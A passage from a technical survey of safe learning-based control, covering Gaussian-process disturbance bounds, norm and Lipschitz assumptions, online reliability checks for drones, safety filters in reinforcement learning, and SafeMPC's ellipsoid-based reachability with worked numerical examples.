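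The noise assumption is easier to understand but can also fail. The car estimates its deceleration by subtracting successive speed readings, so an error in one reading affects two measurements in opposite directions, and their noise is correlated. Sensors can also produce large errors more often than a sub-Gaussian distribution allows. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive uniform bounds for correlated noise and for several kinds of heavy-tailed noise. If the engineer knows only the variance of the noise, the price is high. With 100 grid points covering the space and δ = 0.05, the multiplier on the noise term is about 63, compared with 4.2 for sub-Gaussian noise. (There is also a small correction for the gaps between grid points.)

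### Nobody knows the norm

The most serious objection concerns B. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues observed that control engineers, including Koller and his co-authors, had replaced the theoretical factors with constants because the factors were so conservative and hard to evaluate. With a constant β, the guarantee no longer holds, and β does not grow with the number of measurements, although the original theorems require it to.

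Three years later, Fiedler and colleagues tested the usual constant of 2. They generated 100 functions with norm 10 on an interval and took noisy measurements in only a quarter of it, as if a robot had explored only part of its surroundings. On average, the function left the two-sigma band at some point in the interval for 27% of the data sets. The rate varied so much between functions that a test on only a few could easily have missed the problem.

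They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings and tries only those that it believes to be safe. All 10,000 runs used the same function, again of norm 10:

| How SafeOpt chose β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theorem, with B = 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From the theorem, with the true norm | 0 |

For the last two rows, δ was 0.01, which permits about 100 failures. The number of failures was consistent with the theorem when B was correct but far too high when B was too small.

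Outside a simulation, the true norm is unknown. Mathematicians have many formulas for it, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. In a shorter paper for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say that a reliable bound cannot at present be obtained from established engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large B doesn't help either, because the learner may then find no new setting it can classify as safe to try. In an example from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), the true norm was 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1, and with B = 25 it explored too cautiously to find the best setting in the time available.

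Measurements alone can't give an upper bound on the norm, only a lower one. If we ignore noise, the car's readings of 0.8 m/s² at 10 m and 0.6 m/s² at 20 m are compatible with a norm of 0.94. If ice at 15 m reduced braking by 4 m/s², the two readings could be the same, but the norm would be at least 5.6.

Choosing this bound remains difficult in recent work. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative an open problem, and suggests multiplying the norm of the fitted function by a safety factor. For the car, a factor of 2 would give B = 1.9 and, without noise, a guarantee that the shortfall at 15 m is at most 1.7 m/s², but the ice would cause a larger shortfall. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes that the bound is known. *Optimal kernel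 regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) requires two such bounds, one for the function and one for the noise.

### Sharper bounds

One response is to remove unnecessary conservatism from the rest of the formula. The information capacity γ covers the worst data set the learner could have collected, but a controller only needs a bound for the data it has. Fiedler and colleagues therefore replaced γ with a determinant computed from the actual measurements. In simulations with 50 measurements and the correct kernel and norm, β was between 4.2 and 5.0 for values of δ from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the function always stayed within the band. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) also uses a bound of this type, for a GP approximation intended for safe predictive control.

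Teutsch and colleagues separate two sources of error that βσ combines, noise in the data and uncertainty about the function where there are no data. Only the second needs to be multiplied by B. At the point where the car has taken its first measurement, σ is 0.10 m/s², but nearly all of that comes from noise, and the part that B multiplies is only 0.01 m/s². With B = 10, the norm's contribution to the band falls from 1 m/s² to 0.1 m/s², so overestimating B widens the band only slightly near the data. The separation makes almost no difference halfway between the two measurements, which is also where underestimating B is dangerous.

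### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the function can change, instead of on the norm. Their algorithm, LoSBO, also assumes that the noise never exceeds a known value E. If it measures a safety value y at one setting, every setting within distance r must have a safety value of at least y − E − Lr. LoSBO tries only settings for which this lower bound is above the threshold. It uses the GP only to choose which of them to try next, so a wrong kernel or norm can slow the search but cannot cause an accident.

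The same reasoning can bound a disturbance. Suppose the road's braking shortfall changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre and the measurement noise is at most 0.3 m/s². Given the reading of 0.6 m/s² at 20 m, the shortfall at 15 m is at most 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 m/s², which leaves at least 6.6 m/s² of braking.

This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, as long as both assumptions are true. The ice at 15 m would violate the first assumption, because the shortfall would have to change by at least 0.6 m/s² per metre. A Lipschitz bound therefore rules out the ice by assumption, as a norm bound does. But the Lipschitz bound is easier to judge, because a road engineer can say whether grip could change that quickly, while hardly anyone could say whether a norm of 5.6 is plausible.

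Tokmak and colleagues object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate from data as a norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimating it on the machine would not solve the problem, because those measurements would already have to be safe. They want the constant to come from physics or a detailed simulation, and leave the user to judge whether it is credible. LoSBO also requires bounded noise, which rules out normally distributed noise. It lacks SafeOpt's exploration guarantee, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

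### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (2024) estimates B for safe Bayesian optimisation, and Tokmak and colleagues improve on the approach. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, computes their norms, and uses a value near the largest as B. It repeats this after each measurement, so the estimate can tighten as data accumulate. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two, well within the roughly 10% that the theorem allows. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a failure.

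The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is effectively a prior on the unknown function. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the test provides little evidence about a road with one patch of ice, which the random functions might rarely resemble.

The use of local norms in this work is more promising. Performance often changes sharply at the edge of stability. For example, a system that multiplies its state by 0.9999 at each step settles down, but one that multiplies it by 1.0001 eventually diverges. A norm that covers the whole space has to account for such changes, even if the learner never goes near them. Computing separate norms for small regions around the data avoids this, and also let the algorithm handle up to eight parameters in simulation.

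Wenzel and colleagues offer what is, by their account, the only method so far for estimating the norm that has a solid theoretical foundation and does not treat the function as random. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points. These norms rise towards the true norm along a curve whose form is known from theory, so they can fit the curve and estimate its limit. The method requires the function to be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The theory covers Matérn kernels and similar ones, but not the squared exponential kernel that Akametalu and colleagues use.

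The method also needs exact measurements at points that are all safe to visit. An engineer can get these when approximating an existing controller on a computer, but a car learning about a wet road has only noisy readings from places where it has already braked.

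## Learning the disturbance bound and checking it during operation

Since nobody can yet supply a trustworthy β for a real machine, a bound learned from data may prove wrong while the machine is running. Akametalu and colleagues therefore keep comparing the bound with new measurements, so that the controller can fall back on safer actions when the two disagree.

### From flight data to a safe set

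The method works in rounds. In the first round, the engineer picks a cautious bound by hand. Every later round has four steps:

1. The computer turns the recorded motion into disturbance measurements, the residuals d̂ = ẋ − h(x) − g(x)u, and estimates ẋ by numerical differentiation.
2. It fits a separate GP to each component of the disturbance and chooses the hyperparameters afresh for each batch of data.
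3. At each point on a grid of states, it sets D̂(x) to the GP's mean plus or minus m standard deviations. Akametalu and colleagues suggest an m of 2 or 3.
4. It solves the HJI equation with these bounds, which gives a new safety value function V and a new safe action u*(x).

The bound can differ from state to state, which matters for a drone. *Provably Correct Learning* (Akametalu, 2017) lists an uncertain payload and the ground effect among a drone's disturbances. A payload pulls the drone down at every height, but the ground effect, the extra lift rotors get from the air beneath them, is strong only near the floor. A single bound for the whole room would have to allow for the ground effect at the ceiling too.

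Before Akametalu and colleagues published their method in 2014, Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, had already learned a state-dependent disturbance bound during operation and periodically recomputed the safe set while a learning algorithm ran alongside. They describe their method as the first in robotics to do so. Their quadrotor learned an altitude controller that outperformed their hand-tuned one.

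In the 2014 paper, which both of them also co-wrote, Akametalu and colleagues criticise the earlier scheme for having no principled way to handle outliers, measurement noise, or states between and beyond the data. Earlier approaches also assumed that every new safe set would lie inside the true one, which is often false in practice.

A GP deals with the first problem. The second requires a check between recomputations, which typically take seconds or minutes, according to Fisac and colleagues. That can be too slow. If the engineer assumes D = 0.2 m/s² and the true value is 1 m/s², the car that starts braking from 4 m/s at 4.44 m from the wall hits it 1.3 seconds later. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) shortens the recomputation by updating the old safe set instead of starting again, but the machine still needs protection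 until the update finishes.

### The model reliability margin

At every control step, the controller computes the residual d at the present state and compares it with D̂(x). The *model reliability margin* λ(x) is the distance from d to the edge of D̂(x), divided by the largest such distance for any value inside D̂(x). The distance counts as negative if d is outside. For a disturbance with one component, whose predicted mean is d̄ and standard deviation σ, this simplifies to

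λ = 1 − |d − d̄| / (mσ)

The margin is 1 when the measurement matches the prediction exactly, 0 at the edge of the bound, and negative beyond it.

The controller also stores a critical level V_L, which starts at zero with each new model, and a fixed threshold λ_L between 0 and 1. It follows three rules:

- if λ(x) ≤ λ_L, raise V_L to V(x), unless it is already higher
- if V(x) > V_L, let the learner apply any action
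- otherwise, apply u*(x)

A suspicious measurement therefore shrinks the permitted region to the states with a higher V than the current state. The region cannot grow again until the next model is ready.

In the drone flights, λ_L was 0.1 and m was 2, so the controller reacted to any measurement at least 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. Even if the GP is right and the measurements are exact, this happens at about 7% of independent points. These false alarms restrict the learner somewhat. A higher λ_L would cause more of them, but the controller would also retreat earlier when the bound is wrong.

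### Why one correct level is enough

Suppose the margin falls to the threshold at a state z, and the bound is correct on some level V_S between 0 and V(z). That is, the true disturbance lies in D̂(x) at every state with V(x) = V_S. Akametalu and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe. The controller has just raised V_L to at least V(z), and therefore to at least V_S, so it applies u* at every state on the level V_S. Because the bound is correct there, the system cannot cross that level downwards, by the earlier result about boundaries, and so it stays inside the constraint set.

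V_L never decreases while the model is in use, so this holds until the next model replaces it. The argument then starts again with a new V.

A standard filter needs the bound to be correct on the level V = 0. After a contraction, the bound needs to be correct on only one level, which can be any level from V = 0 up to V(z), and it may be wrong everywhere else. But the controller cannot confirm that such a level exists. The car measures the disturbance along a single path, while a level is a whole curve of distances and speeds, most of which the car has never visited.

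### When the margin is negative

A negative margin means that the measured disturbance is outside the bound. This rules out the level that passes through the present state, but a lower level with a correct bound would still protect the system, because the proof does not depend on the sign of λ. Akametalu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the loss when they write that all theoretical guarantees are lost. Their reason is that u* may lose the game against a disturbance stronger than any it was designed for.

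Both possibilities can be seen with the car. With D = 0.2, the safety value is V = s − v²/3.6. Suppose that a downhill slope pushes the car towards the wall at 1 m/s² everywhere. The first measurement gives λ = 1 − 1/0.2 = −4, and the controller brakes fully at once. From 4 m/s, the outcome depends on where the car took that measurement:

| Distance at first measurement | V at that moment | Outcome |
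|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.56 | Stops 2 m from the wall |
| 8 m | 3.56 | Stops just at the wall |
| 6 m | 1.56 | Hits the wall at 2 m/s |
| 4.44 m | 0 | Hits the wall at 2.7 m/s |

In the first row, V falls from 5.56 to 2 while the car brakes, although u* was supposed to keep it from falling. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the car stays safe. It stays safe because it has room to spare.

Suppose that the slope ends 6 m from the wall and the car never exceeds 4 m/s. Every level from V = 0 to V = 1.56 then lies entirely on flat ground, where the bound is correct, so any of these levels protects the car. Even the unchecked filter would stop it in time. At 10 m, the controller measures λ = −4 in both cases and cannot tell them apart, so braking early is the sensible choice.

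### Four flights

Akametalu and colleagues tested the check on a quadrotor commanded to follow a 60-second altitude path. In the first experiment, they designed the path to go beyond the limits of 0.5 and 2.8 m and to approach the floor and ceiling aggressively.

On the first flight, the drone used a conservative disturbance bound, which agreed with the measurements. The GP trained on that flight then produced a larger safe set, which was too optimistic. Five seconds into the second flight, λ dropped below 0.1 and the controller contracted the permitted region. It did so several more times, and the drone stayed inside the contracted region. The data from this flight gave a third safe set, larger than the first and smaller than the second. Earlier approaches assumed that the estimates would not overshoot in this way.

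The second experiment compared the method with a standard filter that had no online check. Both started with a disturbance bound ten times smaller than before. The lower limit was now 0.2 m, the height at which the drone touches the ground, and the path no longer extended beyond the limits. The drone with the standard filter left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With the check, the margin was negative from the start. The controller raised V_L repeatedly until the drone reached the safest state according to the model, and then computed a new model. The resulting safe set was about as large as the conservative one in the first experiment.

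Each of the four conditions was flown only once, so the flights give no failure rate for either method. The second experiment is also the easiest case to detect, because the bound was wrong everywhere and the first measurements exposed it. The drone would get much less warning if the bound failed only near the floor. The theorem did not apply because no level had a correct bound, and Akametalu and colleagues describe the retreat as the system's best effort.

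### Replacing single measurements with a probability

The formula for λ assumes that every measurement of the disturbance is exact, but real measurements are noisy, and numerical differentiation amplifies the noise. With 30 speed readings per second, an error of 0.01 m/s in each of two successive readings can shift the estimated acceleration by 0.6 m/s².

The problem grows as the model improves. Suppose the car has measured the disturbance 25 times at the same spot, with a noise of 0.1 m/s² and σ_f = 1 m/s². The GP's standard deviation there is 0.02 m/s², so the two-sigma bound extends 0.04 m/s² on either side of the mean. The next reading will fall outside it about 70% of the time because of noise alone.

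Fisac and colleagues replace the comparison with a probability. The engineer chooses the probability p with which the disturbance should lie within D̂(x) at each state. If the disturbance has two components and p is 0.95, each interval must extend 2.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, because the disturbance must lie within both intervals. As new measurements arrive, the controller updates the GP but keeps the old D̂ and V. It then uses all the data so far to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the old bound. If this *local safety confidence* drops below a threshold, the controller applies u*.

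For the car with 25 measurements, a new reading 0.15 m/s² from the mean gives λ = −2.75 under the 2014 formula. The local safety confidence stays at about 95%, because one noisy reading has little effect against 25 others. If the disturbance itself jumps by 1 m/s², two readings reduce the confidence to about 4%. A lasting shift of 0.1 m/s² takes about 17 readings to reduce it to 50%. The response is slow because the GP assumes that the disturbance at a given state never changes, so old readings count as much as new ones. For slowly changing conditions, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the GP, so that old data gradually lose influence.

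The new rule also returns control to the learner once confidence recovers, whereas V_L could only rise. However, the new rule has a weaker guarantee. At the present moment, u* keeps V from falling with a probability at least equal to the local confidence. The guarantee extends to later moments only if some level with a correct bound exists.

Fisac and colleagues therefore also define a *global safety confidence*, the probability that the bound is correct at every state on at least one level set of V between zero and V(x). If a controller intervenes when this confidence drops to a threshold, its probability of staying safe forever has a lower bound. This would answer the objection that a bound can be likely to hold at each state separately and still fail somewhere.

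The probability that the bound holds on a whole level is hard to compute because a level contains infinitely many states, and the available numerical methods can handle joint probabilities for only about 25 points. Fisac and colleagues propose using 25 points on each level and taking the best level. The bound is at least as likely to hold at those 25 points as on the whole level, so this calculation can overstate the true confidence.

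The flight tests relied on the local check. The safety analysis modeled the drone with two state variables, height and vertical speed. The drone learned its altitude controller's parameters by *policy-gradient* reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the controller's score. In one test, the drone began in mid-air with an untrained controller. In another, it started with a conservative model and gradually enlarged its safe set.

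In the most demanding test, the researchers switched on a fan mid-flight, creating a disturbance the drone had never encountered. The drone backed away from the disturbed region when the check was running, but could hit the ground without it, even though the safety controller was designed for worst-case disturbances. Switching on a fan mid-flight violates the assumption that the disturbance depends only on the state, so the drone's escape is evidence that the check works in practice rather than evidence for the theorem.

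### Whether overriding a learner harms what it learns

A filter that keeps the machine safe may still interfere with learning. Akametalu and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The learner has no information about where the safe set ends, so it may keep steering towards the boundary while the filter keeps pushing it back, and the system chatters or stalls. Frequent interventions can also make learning extremely slow. Finally, *on-policy* algorithms, which improve a controller using data from its own actions, assume that the machine carried out the actions they selected, and this assumption fails when the filter overrides an action.

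Their remedy is to tell the learner about the boundary by adding a term to its cost:

C_S(x, u) = C(x, u) − γ log(V(x) − V_L)

The added term hardly changes deep inside the permitted region but grows without limit toward the boundary. With γ = 0.002, the value used in the simulation, the term's slope with respect to V is 0.02 when V is 0.1 above V_L and 2 when V is 0.001 above V_L.

Akametalu and colleagues tried this on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole and balance it without leaving a one-metre track. The motor could push with up to 25 N in either direction, and the disturbance bound was fixed at 5 N. The learner ran for 100 seconds with the extra cost term and 100 seconds without it. With the term, the safety controller intervened less and the system learned to swing the pole up sooner. They report only this comparison, which used no GP and so tests the cost term alone.

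The extra term can also discourage the best safe behaviour, which sometimes runs along the boundary. This happens when a car has to reach the wall as quickly as possible. A learner penalised for being near the boundary will choose a slower approach.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the learner doesn't need to know about the boundary in order to reach the best safe behaviour in the end. They consider a *perfect* filter, which guards the largest possible safe set and replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of it. The reasoning behind the result is simple:

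1. Whatever the learner proposes, the filter turns it into a safe action. No filtered controller can therefore score better than the best safe controller.
2. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the learner can reproduce any safe controller exactly. The best filtered controller therefore scores at least as well as the best safe one.
3. To the learner, the machine and its filter together are just another environment with fixed rules. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one.

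The controller must keep its filter after training. It may have learned to propose unsafe actions near the boundary, because the filter always corrected them.

Akametalu and colleagues' method doesn't meet these conditions. At the boundary, their rule replaces even safe actions with u*. The rules of the environment also change whenever V_L rises or the model is updated, so the third step fails, at least until the model stops changing. A safe set computed from a loose bound is also smaller than the largest possible one.

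In that last case, the argument still helps to trace the loss to the loose disturbance bound. When the filter guards a smaller invariant set, the learner can reach the best behaviour inside that set. The car that starts 8 m from the wall therefore arrives in 4 seconds with D = 1 instead of 3.1 seconds with D = 0.2, and a better bound would remove this delay.

The theorem concerns only the end of learning, so it doesn't contradict the cart-pole result, which was about learning speed. A simulation study by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues examined learning speed with a small wheeled robot on two tasks: driving to a goal among pillars, and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the robot could come to rest safely. With this filter, the robot had no safety violations in either task over five training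 runs with different random seeds, and its final scores matched or exceeded those of two standard learning methods without a filter. It also learned considerably faster in the circling task, probably because the filter prevented the many crashes that come with trying to go faster. There was less to gain in the goal task, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles.

A second filter, which relied only on a neural network's estimate of V, allowed some violations, though fewer than either standard method. Both filters used networks that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues had trained beforehand in the simulator, and the violation counts cover only the later training on the task. A real machine would likewise need a filter before its first trial.

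### Safe sets without a known model

The analysis so far assumes a known model h(x) + g(x)u and a disturbance that doesn't depend on the control input. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, drop both assumptions. They train several neural networks on the same data, use the average prediction as the model, and use a multiple of the spread between the predictions as the disturbance bound. The model error has the form d₁(x) + d₂(x)u, so it can represent a motor that delivers ten per cent less thrust than expected.

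The game is now harder because the control input and the disturbance multiply each other. Wang and colleagues find an exact solution for the case where each input and each error can vary independently within its own interval, and every interval contains zero. If pushing an input in one direction raises V even under the worst error, the controller pushes it as far as it can in that direction. If the error could reverse the input's effect, the safest choice is to set that input to zero.

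Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot. The safety guarantee holds only if the true error is within the bound at every state, and they call the spread between networks a heuristic measure. Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are wrong.

A newer approach skips the model altogether. Without a disturbance, the dynamics enter the equation for V only through the *Hamiltonian*

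H(x, p) = max_u p·f(x, u)

where p stands for the gradient of V. This is the fastest rate at which any control input can raise V. If one underestimates H everywhere, the computed V is too low, and the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

The *data-driven Hamiltonian* method of Choi and colleagues (2025) computes such an underestimate directly from recorded states, inputs and velocities. Suppose full braking slowed the car by 1.5 m/s² when it was 10 m from the wall, and the car's acceleration for a given input and speed changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre. At 7 m and the same speed, full braking must slow it by at least 1.2 m/s². The method repeats this calculation for every recorded input and keeps the one that raises V fastest. The method needs a valid limit on the rate of change, and using a single limit for the whole space makes the result very cautious. A version by Bajelani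 and colleagues (2026) also allows for measurement noise and bounded disturbances.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, replace the limit with a GP for the whole of f. If μ is its mean and Σ its covariance (with a tiny addition that keeps it invertible), their estimate is

Ĥ(x, p) = max_u { p·μ(x, u) − β√(pᵀ Σ(x, u) p) }

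The GP makes a prediction for every input, including those that nobody has tried, and its uncertainty is small near the data.

They offer two ways to choose β. The first is a formula that covers all states and inputs at once. The second covers only the grid on which the computer solves the equation. For the second, they draw 1,000 possible functions from the GP and find the largest number of standard deviations by which each function differs from the mean anywhere on the grid. For 90% confidence, β is the 901st smallest of these numbers. In their first test, this gave a β of 4.73, more than twice the value of 2 that Akametalu and colleagues used.

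The tests compared the methods on two simulated systems with two state variables each. This is how much of the true safe set each method recovered, at 90% confidence for the GP versions:

| System | Method | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from a GP, 100 measurements | Data-driven Hamiltonian | 51% |
| | GP version, β from the formula | 63% |
| | GP version, β from the grid | 75% |
| Random polynomial, 50 measurements | Data-driven Hamiltonian | 11% |
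| | GP version, Matérn kernel, β from the grid | 57% |
| | GP version, squared exponential kernel, β from the grid | 92% |

The comparison even favoured the older method, because Oh, Kim and colleagues gave it a rate limit calculated from the true dynamics. None of the GP sets in the table contained an unsafe state. But the measurements had no noise, and the 90% confidence applies to functions drawn at random from the assumed GP. Fiedler and colleagues reject this kind of guarantee for a machine with one fixed set of dynamics. At 99.9% confidence, the formula's β was so large that the GP version recovered slightly less than the older method on the first system. On the polynomial system, Oh, Kim and colleagues calibrated β on 10,000 of the grid's 100 million combinations of state and input, although the theorem requires all of them.

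The computed sets also cover only one second for the first system and half a second for the second. For the braking car with D = 1, a one-second horizon was too short to reveal a collision half a second later.

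## SafeMPC: always keeping a planned way back

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs calculation classifies every state on a grid, including many that the machine will never visit. SafeMPC, the algorithm of Koller and colleagues, solves a smaller problem at every step. It searches for a plan of a few steps from the current state to a small region where a backup controller is safe. The plan must work for every disturbance within the learned bounds.

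To check a plan, the computer predicts a forward reachable set for each step. This becomes difficult at the second step because a GP gives a mean and a standard deviation at a known point, but the first step's prediction is only a region that contains the state.

### Predicting one step from a whole region

Suppose the state x lies in a region R with centre p, and the controller applies the input u. The next state is h(x, u) + d(x, u). Koller and colleagues replace both functions with simple approximations around p and bound the errors.

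1. They linearise the known model: h(x, u) ≈ h(p, u) + A(x − p), where the matrix A contains the slopes of h at the centre. If the slopes of the j-th component change by at most Mⱼ per unit of distance, the error at distance r from the centre is at most Mⱼr²/2.
2. They replace the disturbance with the GP's mean at the centre, μ(p, u). At the centre itself, the error is at most βσⱼ(p, u), by the uniform confidence bound.
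3. Away from the centre, the true disturbance may differ from its value at the centre by at most Lr, where L is its Lipschitz constant.

The next state is therefore h(p, u) + μ(p, u) + A(x − p) plus an error whose j-th component is at most

bⱼ = βσⱼ(p, u) + Mⱼr²/2 + Lr

Here r is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of R. The linear part shifts and stretches R, and the error adds a box with half-sides b₁, …, bₙ. Repeating the calculation for the next step requires a region of the same type as R, so Koller and colleagues enclose the result in an ellipsoid.

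### Two formulas that need correcting

An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q is the set

E(p, Q) = {x : (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1}

In one dimension, Q is a number and the set is the interval p ± √Q. In several dimensions, the ellipsoid's axes point along the eigenvectors of Q, and each half-axis has a length equal to the square root of its eigenvalue. The radius r is therefore the square root of Q's largest eigenvalue.

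Koller and colleagues write instead that r corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹. For an interval of half-width 0.1, Q is 0.01, so their formula gives a radius of 100. This looks like a misprint, because a more general statement earlier in the same paper includes the square root.

The paper's formula for enclosing the box also looks misprinted. The ellipsoid E(0, n·diag(b₁², …, bₙ²)) passes through every corner of the box, because each of the n terms in the sum equals bⱼ²/(n·bⱼ²) = 1/n. The paper gives the shape matrix as √n·diag(b₁, …, bₙ), without the squares. In one dimension, this gives a half-width of 0.22 for an error of 0.05, which is larger than necessary, and a half-width of 2 for an error of 4, which is too small to cover the box.

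Both formulas reappear in the extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), and in Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The printed radius would make predictions over several steps too wide to be useful. The experiments did produce plans of several steps, so the code presumably used the correct radius.

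The last operation adds the stretched region to the ellipsoid around the box. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, but for any c > 0,

E(p₁, Q₁) + E(p₂, Q₂) ⊂ E(p₁ + p₂, (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂)

To see why, let e₁ and e₂ be the distances that the two ellipsoids extend from their centres in any given direction. The sum of the ellipsoids extends e₁ + e₂ in that direction. Since 2e₁e₂ ≤ e₁²/c + c·e₂², (e₁ + e₂)² is at most (1 + 1/c)e₁² + (1 + c)e₂², which is the square of the enclosing ellipsoid's extent. Choosing c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂), where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, minimises the trace of the new shape matrix. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses the same formula for neural network models.

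### Five steps in one dimension

Consider the system x⁺ = x + u + d(x, u), where x⁺ is the next state. Assume that the confidence term βσ is 0.05 at every centre and that L = 0.1. The known part is linear, so there is no curvature term, and in one dimension the ellipsoid formulas are exact. If the predicted interval has half-width w, the next one has half-width

w⁺ = w + 0.05 + 0.1w = 1.1w + 0.05

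This prediction ignores the fact that the controller will see the state at each step and can correct deviations. Koller and colleagues therefore let each step of the plan be a rule, u = v + F(x − p), where v is the planned input, p the centre of the predicted ellipsoid and F a feedback gain. With F = −0.5, the controller removes half of any deviation:

w⁺ = 0.5w + 0.05 + 0.1·√(1 + 0.5²)·w ≈ 0.61w + 0.05

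The square root appears because a state at distance w from the centre now also receives an input that differs by 0.5w, and the disturbance may depend on both the state and the input.

| Step | Half-width without feedback | Half-width with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.305 | 0.118 |

The half-width reaches about 2.9 after 20 steps and keeps growing without feedback, but never exceeds 0.13 with it. Feedback uses part of the input range, however. When the controller chooses its fifth input, the state may be 0.11 from the predicted centre, so the plan has to keep 0.055 of input in reserve in either direction. Koller and colleagues choose the gains in advance and optimise only the planned inputs, because optimising both seemed numerically difficult.

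Their 2019 version adds a second way to predict, which follows the slope of the GP's mean instead of treating the mean as constant across the region. The error bound becomes

β(σ + L_σ r) + (M + M_μ)r²/2

where L_σ limits how fast the GP's standard deviation changes and M_μ limits how fast the slopes of its mean change. The Lipschitz constant of the unknown disturbance has disappeared. What remains are properties of known functions, which a computer can bound by global optimisation.

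If the GP in the example predicts a mean of zero and the same standard deviation everywhere, L_σ and M_μ are zero. The half-width after five steps is then 0.25 without feedback and 0.097 with it. But the second prediction is not always tighter. After the car's first measurement on the wet road, the standard deviation rose from 0.10 to 0.80 m/s² within five metres, an average of 0.14 m/s² per metre. With β = 2, this adds at least 0.28 m/s² per metre somewhere on that stretch, nearly three times the Lipschitz constant of 0.1 assumed for the same road.

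### The planning problem and the terminal set

At every step, SafeMPC looks for the planned inputs v₀, …, v_{T−1} that minimise a cost J, subject to these conditions:

- R₀ is the present state, and each Rₖ₊₁ is the prediction from Rₖ
- R₁, …, R_{T−1} lie inside the constraint set
- every input that the plan could apply is within the physical limits
- R_T lies inside the terminal set

The constraint set and the terminal set must have flat sides, each given by an inequality of the form ax ≤ c, where a is a row of numbers. Every point in an ellipsoid E(p, Q) satisfies such an inequality if ap + √(aQaᵀ) ≤ c. In one dimension, this means the centre plus the half-width must not exceed the limit. The cost J can be chosen freely, for example to reward progress on a task or visits to states where the model is uncertain.

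The last condition decides how far the system can venture. Suppose that the terminal set in the example is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, that the input cannot exceed 0.3 in either direction, and that the GP's mean is zero. With a horizon of one step, the controller can push the state back by 0.3. The prediction then has a half-width of 0.05, so its centre must be within 0.15 of zero. The system can therefore be at most 0.45 from zero. The limits for longer horizons follow in the same way:

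| Horizon | Confidence term 0.05, no feedback | Confidence term 0.05, feedback | Confidence term 0.02, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 4 | no plan | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| 5 | no plan | 1.41 | 1.58 |

A longer horizon gives the controller more time to return, but it also widens the final prediction. Without feedback, the four-step prediction has a half-width of 0.23 and cannot fit into the terminal set from any starting point. Once data have reduced the confidence term to 0.02, horizons of four and five steps work and reach the farthest.

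### What happens when the search fails

Sometimes the solver finds no plan that meets all the conditions. SafeMPC then falls back on the last plan it found:

1. The system starts in the terminal set, with a stored plan that consists of T copies of the backup controller.
2. At each step, the solver searches for a new plan. If it finds one, this replaces the stored plan.
3. If it finds none, the algorithm deletes the step that it has just carried out from the stored plan and appends the backup controller at the end.
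4. The controller applies the first step of the stored plan.

Koller and colleagues prove that the system is δ-safe under this rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the uniform confidence bound holds at all points and after every model update. They show by induction that if the bound holds, then at every moment, following the stored plan and then the backup controller forever would satisfy all constraints.

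*Start.* The system is in the terminal set and the stored plan contains only the backup controller, which is safe there by assumption.

When a new plan replaces the old one, the true states lie inside the predicted ellipsoids, which lie inside the constraint set. The last ellipsoid lies inside the terminal set, and the backup controller keeps the system safe from any state in that set.

If the search fails, the system still has the stored plan, which was safe one step ago. Removing the step already taken leaves the rest of the same safe trajectory. Appending the backup controller to the end of the plan changes nothing, because it would have taken over there anyway.

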